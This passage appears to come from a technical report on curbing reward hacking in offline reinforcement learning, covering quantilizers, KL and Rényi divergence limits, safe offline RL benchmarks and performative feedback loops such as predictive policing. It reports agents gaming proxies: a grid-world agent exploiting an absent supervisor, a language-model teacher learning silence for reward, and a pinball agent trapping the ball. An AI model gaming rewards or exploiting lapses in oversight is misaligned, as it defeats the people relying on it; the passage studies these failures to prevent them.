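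In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider the guarantee weak against the worst possible proxy. They train the policy against the least favourable true reward that still has correlation r with the proxy. In the example above with χ² at 0.36, their formula guarantees a gain of about 0.20 instead of 0.175. Their policies had better worst-case results than the original method's across the environments they tested. But in states the base policy never visits, the correlation gives no information about the true reward, which could be arbitrarily bad.

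Both groups trained their policies in simulators. Laidlaw and colleagues stress that offline learning has a different difficulty, a lack of data. They leave the use of offline learning against flawed rewards to future work. Their method runs the learned policy to find out which states it reaches. An office with only old files would have to predict those states, and its predictions would be least reliable where the policy departed most from the records.

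### When the constraint blocks improvement as well

Even an accurate occupancy constraint may not separate an exploit from a real improvement. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested this with three fixed policies in each of four small grid worlds. The safe policy stopped learning before it could discover the exploit, the exploiting policy trained on the observed reward, and the oracle policy trained on the true reward. The researchers scored each policy by its observed reward minus λ times its divergence from the safe policy's occupancy measure, then checked whether any positive λ ranked the oracle policy first.

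Suppose the safe policy earns 10, the oracle 14 and the exploit 30, with a divergence of 2 for the oracle and 3 for the exploit. The oracle beats the safe policy only if λ is below (14 − 10)/2 = 2, and it beats the exploit only if λ is above (30 − 14)/(3 − 2) = 16, so no λ satisfies both conditions. If the exploit's divergence were 12, any λ between 1.6 and 2 would work. A suitable λ therefore exists only if the exploit is much further from past behaviour than the oracle is, relative to the extra reward it brings.

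The table gives the percentage of ten training runs in which at least one value of λ worked. Both types of policy are based on value estimates. "Soft" policies are more likely to choose actions with higher estimates, while "greedy" policies choose the action with the highest estimate except for occasional random moves.

| Policies | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
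|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the sixteen combinations, no λ worked in any run. One of the failures was in Rocks and Diamonds, where the agent should collect diamonds but can press a switch that makes rocks appear valuable.

The tomato-watering results seem to conflict with those of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose occupancy constraint did very well in another tomato-watering grid world. Their base policy was trained on the true reward and then given a 10 per cent chance of random moves, so it was already close to the best behaviour. The safe policy of Opryshko and colleagues was trained in a version of the world without the exploit, and could be further from the best behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues also ranked three given policies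 and did not train one under the penalty, so a fourth policy might score higher than all of them. Together, the two papers suggest that an occupancy constraint works best when past conduct was already nearly right.

Opryshko and colleagues propose a different safeguard. Before learning from a new experience, their program predicts how it would behave if it learned from the experience and if it didn't. It discards the experience if its current estimates rate the resulting behaviour as worse. The method came close to the oracle's performance in all seven tasks. But the program needs a starting dataset without exploits, and an office whose officials sometimes broke the rules does not have one.

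### When the world changes after the records end

An occupancy measure depends on both the environment and the policy. The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues compares two policies in the same environment, so it gives no protection if the registry slows down. A policy identical to the officials' would then have a divergence of zero but still leave destitute claimants without money for a month.

The law can change too. Suppose a business covered by the US order on cash reports in Texas and New Mexico had trained software on older records. The software would have learned that a $5,000 transaction needs no report, but failing to report one would have become a violation as soon as the order took effect.

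Events can also change what the records mean. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters et al., 2026) describes how Baltimore police pulled back for about a month in 2015 after Freddie Gray, a 25-year-old Black man, died of injuries sustained in police custody. They made fewer arrests, while homicides and shootings rose. A program that used arrests to measure crime would have shown the city getting safer.

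People notice many such changes from complaints, the news or a new instruction, and adjust. An offline policy adjusts only if the change appears in its state or someone retrains it. Retraining is risky when enforcement has weakened, as the Absent Supervisor grid world shows. The shortest path to the goal there runs through a forbidden cell. During initial training, a supervisor always punishes the agent for entering it. Later, the supervisor is present only half the time, although entering the cell is just as wrong. In tests by Opryshko and colleagues, an ordinary learning program learned to exploit the weaker enforcement. The same change would not have affected a policy that had stopped learning.

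### When many copies act at once

A record of what happened when one person took an action usually assumes that everybody else carried on as normal. Suppose 1,000 drivers cross a town each morning. The main road takes 20 minutes however many use it. A side street past a school takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars. In the records 50 drivers used the side street, and it took them 11 minutes. The council considers up to 200 cars safe. (The town is invented.)

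A navigation program trained on these records correctly learns that a driver saves nine minutes by taking the side street. If all 1,000 drivers follow its advice, the journey takes 30 minutes and five times the safe number of cars pass the school. Each driver has done something familiar and lawful, but the program's value estimate, which was accurate for one extra car, is badly wrong when all 1,000 take the side street.

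Researchers study such effects as *performative prediction*. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a shift in the data caused by deploying a model. The shift can make a prediction false or self-fulfilling. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives traffic forecasts as an example of predictions that can defeat themselves. It traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who held that any influential economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Later scholars replied that a forecast can account for its own effect, provided outcomes vary continuously with forecasts. In the town, a forecast of 20 minutes for the side street comes true if it leads 500 drivers to go that way.

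*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence people, but shows that these accurate predictions are often undesirable. With 500 cars on the side street, every journey takes 20 minutes, so nobody saves time compared with the main road, and the street carries two and a half times the safe number of cars.

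Reinforcement learning has a corresponding theory, in which the transition probabilities and rewards depend on the policy in use. A *performatively stable* policy is the best response to the conditions it creates, like the one that sends 500 cars down the side street. A *performatively optimal* policy earns the most reward when its effects on those conditions are included. In the town, it would send 250 cars down the side street, and the average journey would take 18.75 minutes. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier work sought only stable policies, through repeated retraining, and aims for the optimal one instead.

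The policy can earn more reward by anticipating its own effects, but 250 cars is still above the council's limit. It would stay within the limit only if someone added the limit to the reward or imposed it as a constraint. The program also needs data on what happens when hundreds of cars use the street, which records of 50 cars cannot provide.

### When decisions shape the next records

Once a policy is in use, its decisions enter the records used to train its successor. Predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur so that police can patrol there, is the best-studied example. Sending a patrol to a neighbourhood is among the most familiar police actions. But officers find more crime where they patrol, and software trained on their records then directs them back to the same places.

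Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved in a mathematical model that this loop can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. The model works like an urn with balls of two colours, one colour for each neighbourhood. Each day the police draw a ball and patrol that neighbourhood. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. In the simplest version, with equal crime rates and one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run division of patrols is equally likely, so early luck decides which neighbourhood gets most of the policing. Ensign and colleagues found that crimes reported by the public weaken the loop but do not remove it. They proposed changing the data that enters the system so that it could learn the true crime rate.

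Semsar and colleagues used real crime records to simulate the loop in Baltimore over 300 days from January 2019. In their model, k officers in a neighbourhood detect each crime there with probability 1 − 0.5^k. If two neighbourhoods each have eight crimes, the police will detect about four in the neighbourhood with one officer and about seven in the neighbourhood with three.

The researchers compared PredPol, a predictive system, with two versions of the older practice of hot spots policing, which sends officers where recorded crime is densest. They ran eight settings, varying the number of officers (40 or 400), whether crimes reported by the public were included, and whether the setting covered all crimes or only aggravated assaults. Police became more concentrated over time. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings. In five it also had the smallest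 gap between the average police shares of Black and White neighbourhoods.

The practice that predictive policing replaced had a similar feedback problem, which complicates the usual criticism of predictive policing. In some settings the bias was towards over-policing White neighbourhoods, unlike in earlier studies of other cities. Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol amplified bias faster and might do worse over a longer period. Their results are mixed, because in most settings the gap in average police share changed fastest under a version of hot spots policing. The simulation treated actual crimes as fixed, so it shows how patrols distort the records but not how they affect crime.

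These policing systems do not use offline reinforcement learning, but a constrained policy can enter a similar loop if each round of training measures closeness to the latest records. Suppose the depot retrains its policy on the previous policy's decisions, and each new version releases crates five percentage points more often than the last. Each version stays within about 0.006 nats of the one before, but after five rounds the policy releases a crate on 75 per cent of days, and a stock of 300 reaches the legal limit in about 200 days. The depot could prevent this by always measuring closeness to the original managers' decisions, but those records grow more out of date every year.

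## How much protection does closeness to past behaviour give?

A policy that stays close to the original records protects people only if staying close makes violations unlikely, which depends on how engineers measure closeness. The *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in 2015, has one of the strongest simple guarantees. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what competent officials do, ranks the actions by expected reward, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. At q = 0.1, it chooses among the best-scoring tenth of what officials do.

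At q = 1, a quantilizer copies the trusted distribution. Carey (2019) notes in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that as q approaches zero, the quantilizer picks the best-scoring action within the support. Maximising reward under a support constraint is therefore the limiting case, where the quantilizer's guarantee has disappeared.

### The quantilizer's guarantee

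Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Drawing only from the top tenth makes each action there ten times as likely and rules out the rest. In general,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does that the reward leaves out, with c(a) never below zero. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

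Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. As MIRI's *New paper* explains, this means at most 10 times as high at q = 0.1 and 100 times at q = 0.01. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. If c is 1 for a breach of some norm and 0 otherwise, the bound applies to the probability of a breach. At q = 0.1, a breach that officials commit once in a million cases occurs at most once in 100,000.

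The unlawful refusals made up 2 per cent of the agency's files. With the same q, they could make up at most 20 per cent of the quantilizer's decisions, and they would reach that limit because they score highest.

A policy can guarantee the bound on harm only if it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under past behaviour, since all the harm could lie in a single action. Among policies that respect this cap, the quantilizer earns the most reward, because it gives the best-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows.

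The guarantee assumes that the trusted distribution does little harm, and that the program can draw from that distribution rather than from a rough estimate of it. It also counts harms without subtracting hidden benefits. Suppose 1 per cent of officials' actions each cause a hidden harm of 100, another 1 per cent each bring a hidden benefit of 100, and the rest have no hidden effect, so the average is zero. If the harmful actions score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes only those, and its average hidden effect is −100.

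Carey worked out that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when hidden effects can make an outcome far worse than the reward suggests but not much better. If they can make it far better but only a little worse, either copying or full optimisation gives a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only exact copying guarantees anything. Norm violations mostly fit the first case, because a breach makes the outcome worse than the reward suggests, while compliance rarely makes it much better.

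### Choosing from the better half twenty times

In this guarantee, an "action" is everything the program does from its first step to its last. It is easier to quantilize each step separately, but that gives much weaker protection. Suppose a program makes 20 decisions in a row, and each time picks at random from the better-scoring half of what officials do at that point. Each choice at most doubles an action's probability, but the doublings multiply:

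2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

Officials would choose from the better half 20 times in a row in about one run out of a million, while the program does so in every run.

A quantilizer that ranked complete 20-step strategies at q = 0.5 would at most double the probability of any of them. The program could match that guarantee one step at a time if it discarded no more than the worst 3.4 per cent of actions at each step, because 0.966²⁰ is about 0.5. Alternatively, it could draw several complete strategies from the trusted distribution and keep the one with the highest score. With ten draws, no strategy becomes more than ten times as likely, but the program has to predict how each drawn strategy would turn out before it acts.

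The multiplication matters less when each breach is a separate act. If harms simply add up and no decision affects the next, quantilizing each step at q = 0.5 at most doubles the total expected harm. An unlawful refusal on the first day is a breach by itself, so the factor of two would apply to it. Structuring depends on how deposits combine, so the factor of a million applies.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions by replacing the unknown cost with an unknown penalty term in the reward. It also gives a polynomial-time algorithm. The extension similarly assumes that costs are independent, and it would not cover structuring unless the state recorded the earlier deposits.

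### Tests of quantilizers

Carey tested the idea in three simulated games. In each, the program received recordings of people playing and a reward that captured only part of the aim.

| Game | Reward the program received | What a reward-maximising program did |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
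| Video Pinball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers to score indefinitely |

The quantilizers ranked the recorded runs by this reward and learned to imitate the top fraction. In all three games they did better on the true aim than the reward-maximising program. A quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation of all the runs only in Hopper, at q = 0.01. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

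Video Pinball was the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied, so it should have been the best case. Its disappointing result may be partly due to a shortage of examples. Carey had 380 recorded runs of Video Pinball, so the top 1 per cent contained about 4 runs, compared with 38 of the 3,835 for Hopper. A real office would have the same problem, because a small q leaves few files to learn from.

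### Is a quantilizer useful enough to be worth having?

LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of posts on a forum for AI safety, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Critics on the forum argue that it is safe only because it is a weak optimiser. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻²⁰ performs about as well as an ordinary optimiser that can use only about 20 bits to describe its strategy, because both effectively choose the best of about a million candidates. On this view, limiting an ordinary optimiser's output would provide all the protection that the quantilizer's random choice does.

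A related objection is that difficult tasks require unlikely actions. Almost nothing people ordinarily do would cure a cancer, so a program meant to find a cure must do something very unlikely under the trusted distribution. This requires a small q, which also permits very unlikely harms.

Defenders reply that the proposal is for tasks where doing somewhat better than a competent person is enough. An office that wants its claims handled as well as its best tenth of officials would handle them needs only q = 0.1. They compare the proposal with unrestricted optimisation, which has no bound. Both sides accept that the trusted distribution has to be safe, and some participants consider this a bigger problem than the factor 1/q. A language model trained on human writing, for example, can imitate malicious people as well as conscientious ones.

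### How much a KL budget allows

Engineers more often limit the KL divergence than the probability ratio itself. Suppose an event has probability p under past behaviour. The smallest total KL divergence that can raise it to P is

P · ln(P/p) + (1 − P) · ln((1 − P)/(1 − p)).

For an event with a probability of one in a million, raising P to 0.76 makes the first term about 10.3 and the second about −0.3. A budget of 10 nats therefore allows a policy to do in 76 per cent of runs what past officials would do in one run out of a million. The table gives the highest probability that each budget allows.

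| Probability under past behaviour | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 3 nats | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 36% | 77% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 16% | 40% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26% | 76% |

These are worst cases, and a policy reaches them only if the event brings a higher reward. A quantilizer with q = 0.37 also stays within 1 nat, but it cannot raise a one-in-a-million event above about three in a million. The KL limit is so much looser because it is an average, which lets a policy use the whole budget on one event and otherwise behave as officials did.

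For the same reason, the total divergence over a run matters more than the divergence per step. The total is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so 0.01 nats a step comes to 10 nats after 1,000 steps. The depot's policy diverged by only 0.005 nats a day, but that added up to 5 nats over the 1,000 days in which its stock drifted to the legal limit. If engineers limit only the average per step, a longer run also allows the policy to diverge more at a single decisive step.

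### Closeness to a model of past behaviour

So far the budget has measured distance from what people did, but a program usually has only a model of that behaviour. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to the model without staying close to what people did.

Suppose officials never close a certain kind of file as abandoned. After seeing 1,000 such files, a cautious model might still give closure a probability of 0.001, because 1,000 examples cannot prove that it never happens. The model is excellent by the usual measure, with a KL divergence from the officials to the model of only about 0.001 nats. But a policy limited to a KL divergence of 1 nat from the model can close 22 per cent of these files, even though its divergence from the officials is infinite. A support constraint based on such a model also fails, because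 the model gives every action a positive probability.

Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result about an idealised imitator. The imitator gives every computer program that could be generating the officials' actions an initial weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, so simpler explanations start with more weight. As data arrive, it shifts weight towards the programs that predicted well.

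Let E be an event that has never occurred, such as the first claim under a new benefit. Every program has a twin that behaves identically until E, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. The twin needs Δ extra bits of instructions to recognise E and pursue the reward, so it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight. The two make the same predictions until E occurs, so earlier data cannot change their relative weights. When E occurs, the imitator still gives the twins' behaviour a probability of at least roughly 2^(−Δ). Switching to that behaviour therefore adds at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, to a policy's divergence from the imitator, however long the behaviour continues.

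A policy could therefore imitate officials until something new happened, then use its budget for departing from their behaviour. More training data barely helps. With more data, the simplest event that has not yet occurred becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. The imitator is also idealised, since no computer can run it exactly, and real networks may generalise differently. High reward implies bad conduct only when the reward omits something important.

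### The silent teacher

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained to continue text, served as the base policy and also played the student. The teacher earned reward when a separate program classified the student's replies as positive in tone. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (word fragments).

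The researchers first tried the common method, a fixed penalty for divergence at each token. A weak penalty stopped constraining the program once it had found a profitable strategy, and a strong one kept it from learning anything. They then built into the program a strict limit on total divergence in each conversation.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student tended to respond with empty replies, which count as neutral and earn 0.5 out of 1. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing the pattern added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same behaviour but could not fully establish it.

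The language model GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. It chose the untrained model's teaching over the 10-nat teacher's in 84.7 per cent of pairs, and over the 20-nat teacher's in 88.7 per cent. It chose the 10-nat teacher's over the 20-nat teacher's in 82.3 per cent.

Doubling the length of the conversation under the same total divergence budget halved the average divergence per token. The 10-nat teacher was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat teacher was silent more often. Under a limit on the average per token, this change would have counted as an improvement.

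Cohen and colleagues argue that this teacher was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and they doubt that even that share of real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you." Their guess is reasonable, but nobody counted how often such conversations occur. Internet text includes broken and half-empty transcripts, so Mixtral may have been reproducing its data quite faithfully.

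The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10. The researchers discarded one of the four because the program had learned too little. They also acknowledge that the experiment did not test the theorem's claim that strategies with nearly maximal reward are simple. It does show a policy finding a simple pattern that has a low probability under the model at first, then repeating it with little further divergence from the model. In an office, the equivalent might be asking every claimant for one more document. A model of past officials would give another such request a high probability in any file that already contained ten.

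### Would another measure or another model work better?

Cohen and colleagues show that replacing KL divergence with *total variation distance* would weaken the protection. Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving 5 per cent of the probability to the highest-reward strategy gives a distance of 0.05, whether officials followed that strategy daily or never. A finite KL limit, by contrast, rules out anything the reference never does. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise reward, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people.

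Their own proposal changes the reference. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the officials and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose three models remain:

| | Approve | Ask for a document | Refuse | Ask a human for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 20% | 10% | – |
| Model B | 80% | 18% | 2% | – |
| Model C | 90% | 10% | 0% | – |
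| Cautious imitator | 70% | 10% | 0% | 20% |

The lowest values add up to 80 per cent, so the imitator asks for help the other 20 per cent of the time. If the true description of the officials is in the set, the imitator never overestimates the probability of any action. A policy within 1 nat of the imitator is then also within 1 nat of the officials. An engineer can keep more models in the set to make it as likely as desired that the true description is among them, but the models then disagree more and the imitator asks for help more often.

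A theorem from earlier work shows that the requests become rarer, because the cubes of their probabilities add up to a finite number over all time. There can still be many requests. If the probability of asking at decision t were t^(−0.4), that sum would be finite, but the program would ask about 6,600 times in its first million decisions. Like DAgger, the method also needs an expert to consult. Nobody yet knows how to run a close approximation on a large model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. The method also does not protect against violations that the officials did commit.

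### When a few errors in the reward are enormous

A proxy reward can be unreliable even when the reference policy is exact and the KL budget is tiny. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits a proxy reward into the outcome's true value and an error term. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are not exponentially rare, a policy can raise the average proxy reward without limit while its KL divergence from the base policy approaches zero.

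Suppose the office rewards its software for money recovered from overpayments, and a misplaced decimal point occasionally records an enormous recovery. Let the chance of an error larger than t be 1/t³, which at t = 100,000 is one in a thousand million million. A policy that raises this chance to 1 in 10,000 adds at least 10 to the average reward, yet its KL divergence from past behaviour is only 0.0024 nats. With a larger t, the same gain requires even less divergence. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, raising it to 1 in 10,000 at t = 100,000 would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

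This result is less alarming for norms than the paper's title suggests, because the policy departs from the officials in only about one file in 10,000. It therefore commits few additional breaches, though these could still matter if they are very harmful. The office does lose the benefit of training, since the recorded reward rises sharply while the true value stays about the same. With a larger budget, the policy can do more damage by exploiting the same errors in the recorded reward.

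Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the true value without limit. They examined two reward models, which score language models' answers according to human preferences. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the best of them 1 per cent of the time would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

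The assumption that errors are independent of quality is less plausible than the assumption that they are light-tailed. Earlier experiments found that optimising such scores too hard lowers true quality, which should not happen if both assumptions held. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on quality, so that answers with large errors also tend to be bad.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence,

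D_α = (1/(α − 1)) · ln Σ π^α · π_β^(1−α),

where a higher α penalises large probability ratios more heavily. As α approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence, and as α grows without limit it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, which a quantilizer caps at ln(1/q). In the example of the misplaced decimal point, the KL divergence is 0.0024 nats but the Rényi divergence at α = 2 is about 16. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the reward finite even under the heavy-tailed errors they study. In their experiments, higher values of α also kept the proxy closer to the true reward than KL did.

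### Recent evidence for and against KL penalties

KL penalties help in some tests. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that with an ordinary proxy reward, a language model did much better when trained with a KL penalty than without one. With a reward model designed to avoid overestimates, the language model trained without the penalty did better. This suggests that the penalty was compensating for faults in the reward and hurt performance once those faults were corrected.

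*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control "a last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a bad proxy without fixing the proxy. The paper also cites large training runs for reasoning that succeeded without a KL penalty. The developers of one such run argued that a model may need to move far from its starting point to reason better.

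The most favourable recent result comes from Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. While training a model by reinforcement learning, they used a KL penalty to preserve a reference persona, the model's characteristic way of responding. The share of answers that exploited flaws in the reward fell from between 42 and 55 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. By contrast, Opryshko and colleagues often found no penalty strength in their grid worlds that both blocked the exploit and kept the improvement. A penalty can evidently work well when it targets what separates the exploit from the improvement. However, Zhao, Wu and colleagues studied a model's own earlier behaviour and did not test whether a policy learned from office files would obey the law.

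### When closeness does protect

Suppose officials would commit some violation in only one complete run out of a million, and an office wants the policy to commit it in fewer than one run in 1,000. By the formula above, the total KL budget must be no more than about 0.006 nats. That leaves little room for improvement, since the possible gain in reward shrinks with the square root of the budget. Capping the largest probability ratio at 1,000 gives the same protection and is less restrictive here, because any complete strategy can become up to 1,000 times as likely.

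Either limit must be calculated from the probability that the violation occurs at least once in a complete run. Officials who unlawfully refuse 2 per cent of claims are almost certain to do so at least once in 1,000 files, and a policy with a budget of zero would do the same. The reference model must also give accurate probabilities for rare conduct in the situations the policy will meet. If it gives a violation a probability of one in 1,000 when the true figure is one in a million, the policy starts at the office's limit before it has used any of its budget.

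Closeness therefore protects people when the violation is rare over whole strategies, the reference describes past conduct accurately, and the total budget is small.

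## What must be added to the records for a policy to respect norms?

When violations were common, or nobody has an accurate model of past conduct, the program needs information about the norm itself. Safe offline reinforcement learning, the branch of the field that deals with this problem, usually supplies it as a cost. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, write the standard problem as

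maximise E[V_r(s)] subject to E[V_c(s)] ≤ κ and D(π ‖ π_β) ≤ ε.

V_r and V_c are a policy's expected total reward and expected total cost from its starting state s. As before, κ is the cost limit and ε is the allowed divergence.

The cost limit expresses the norm, and the divergence limit keeps the estimates of both reward and cost reliable. A policy can meet either limit without meeting the other. Suppose each unlawful refusal at the benefits agency has a cost of 1 and the cost limit κ is zero. A policy that copies the 1,000 officials exactly has a divergence of zero, but it breaks the cost limit because it unlawfully refuses 2 per cent of claims. A policy that pays every claimant on the first day, without waiting for the missing document, has a cost of zero because it never refuses anyone. But no official ever did this, so its KL divergence is infinite, and the files contain no evidence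 of what would happen.

Sometimes no policy meets both limits, as with the interviews for which no officer ever called the interpreter that the law requires.

A cost limit above zero also lets a policy break the norm up to that limit. If κ permits 10 unlawful refusals in 1,000 files, the best policy under that limit makes all 10, because each earns four extra points. All 10 refused claimants could be among the 50 without a fixed address.

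### Cost labels on the records

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of over 75,000 simulated runs from 38 robot and driving tasks, with a cost recorded at every step. Keswani and colleagues compared eight methods, including their own, FOCAL, on 26 of these tasks. A policy passed a task if its average cost per run was no more than 5 or 10, depending on the simulator. The table shows each method's number of failed tasks and its average reward over all 26 tasks. A reward of 1 matches the best recorded run.

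| Method | How it uses the cost labels | Tasks over the limit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Ignores them | 26 | 0.53 |
| BCQ-Lag | Adds a penalty for cost | 25 | 0.60 |
| COptiDICE | Corrects how often the policy visits each state and action | 24 | 0.50 |
| CDT | Predicts actions from a target reward and cost | 16 | 0.49 |
| CPQ | Penalises unsafe and unfamiliar actions | 14 | 0.09 |
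| LSPC | Imitates the better recorded actions | 11 | 0.51 |
| FISOR | Treats feasible and infeasible states differently | 0 | 0.36 |
| FOCAL | Treats feasible and infeasible states differently | 0 | 0.45 |

BCQ-Lag again did hardly better than behaviour cloning, despite having the labels. Liu and colleagues trace such failures to errors in estimating future cost. Underestimates make the penalty too small to matter, while overestimates make the policy too cautious. CPQ met the limit in all nine driving tasks, but earned less reward than the worst recorded run. An average can also hide many failures. LSPC's average cost over the 26 tasks was 0.97 times the limit, but it exceeded the limit in 11 of them.

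FISOR and FOCAL ask whether a violation is still avoidable. A state is *feasible* if some policy could avoid every violation from there on. If an officer requests a birth certificate on day five of a destitute claimant's ten days, nothing has gone wrong yet, but the certificate takes a week, so the file is already in an infeasible state. Both methods estimate

V_h(s) = min over policies of the highest h(s_t) at any future step,

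where h is −1 in a state without a cost and 25 in a state with one. The state is feasible if V_h(s) ≤ 0. Because the formula uses the highest value and not the sum, later good conduct cannot offset a violation.

FOCAL trains the policy to increase reward in feasible states and to reduce violations in infeasible ones, while staying near the recorded actions in both. When the policy runs, it generates several actions, discards those it estimates to be unsafe, and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none remains, it takes the least dangerous. Keswani and colleagues state that this filtering "reduces, but does not eliminate" violations. FOCAL's average cost was zero in 10 of the 26 tasks, but about 3.5 per run in the driving tasks, within the limit of 5.

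Cost labels can deal with violations that people committed, such as the 20 unlawful refusals. They don't help with the procurement officials, because all 200 careers were lawful and have a cost of zero. FOCAL would therefore rate every state as feasible, including those that lead to the unlawful career. Labels also reflect conditions when the records were made. If requests for certificates never delayed a payment in the old files, the program will still predict no cost from them after the registry has closed half its counters.

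### Removing violations before training

An office could instead delete the bad files and train on the rest. Liu and colleagues tested this with behaviour cloning in 23 tasks. A program that imitated all the runs exceeded the cost limit in 17 tasks, while one that imitated only runs within the limit exceeded it in 4. Filtering also reduced average reward, from 0.34 to 0.27 in one of the three simulators and from 0.49 to 0.20 in the driving simulator. In one driving task, filtering raised the cost from 1.8 to 3.25 times the limit.

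Safe-Support Q-Learning, the method of Lim and colleagues, can also start from filtered records. Its learned policy has the same form as the KL-penalised one, π_β · exp(Q/α), but with π_β fitted to the safe records. They warn that the fitted policy "does not strictly guarantee safety".

A learned policy can greatly amplify the small probability that a fitted model leaves on unsafe conduct. Suppose the agency deletes its 20 unlawful files, but the fitted model still gives a first-day refusal a probability of 0.001. If the program correctly estimates that refusing earns four extra points, then at α = 0.5 the learned policy refuses 75 per cent of such claims. Deleting the files also removes the evidence that these refusals were wrong. Lim and colleagues point out that a program trained without observing unsafe steps has no explicit signal for distinguishing them from safe ones.

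### Good behaviour from the wrong reward

Nevertheless, there is good evidence that clean records can sometimes be enough, even when the reward is badly wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) took standard datasets and replaced the true reward with zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, or its own negative. They trained about 16,000 programs with five offline algorithms. In one task, a simulated robot had to hop forward quickly without falling over. Programs trained on the false rewards often did much better than the policy that produced the data, and sometimes better than programs trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright for longer, although none of the false rewards encouraged this.

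Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with selective data. Many offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to anything the records do not cover. This gives the program an incentive to stay where the records continue, which the researchers call a *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic program approximately maximises whatever reward it receives, subject to staying within the data over the long term. Staying within the data over the long term is stricter than a support constraint on each action, because a recorded action can lead to a state where the records stop. In the hopping task, the simulator ended each run soon after the robot reached a bad position, so a robot that fell would also have left the data.

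The effect is simpler to see in a small grid world, where the true reward was +1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava. Any recorded run that touched lava ended early. A pessimistic program reached the key with each of the three false rewards, while behaviour cloning failed.

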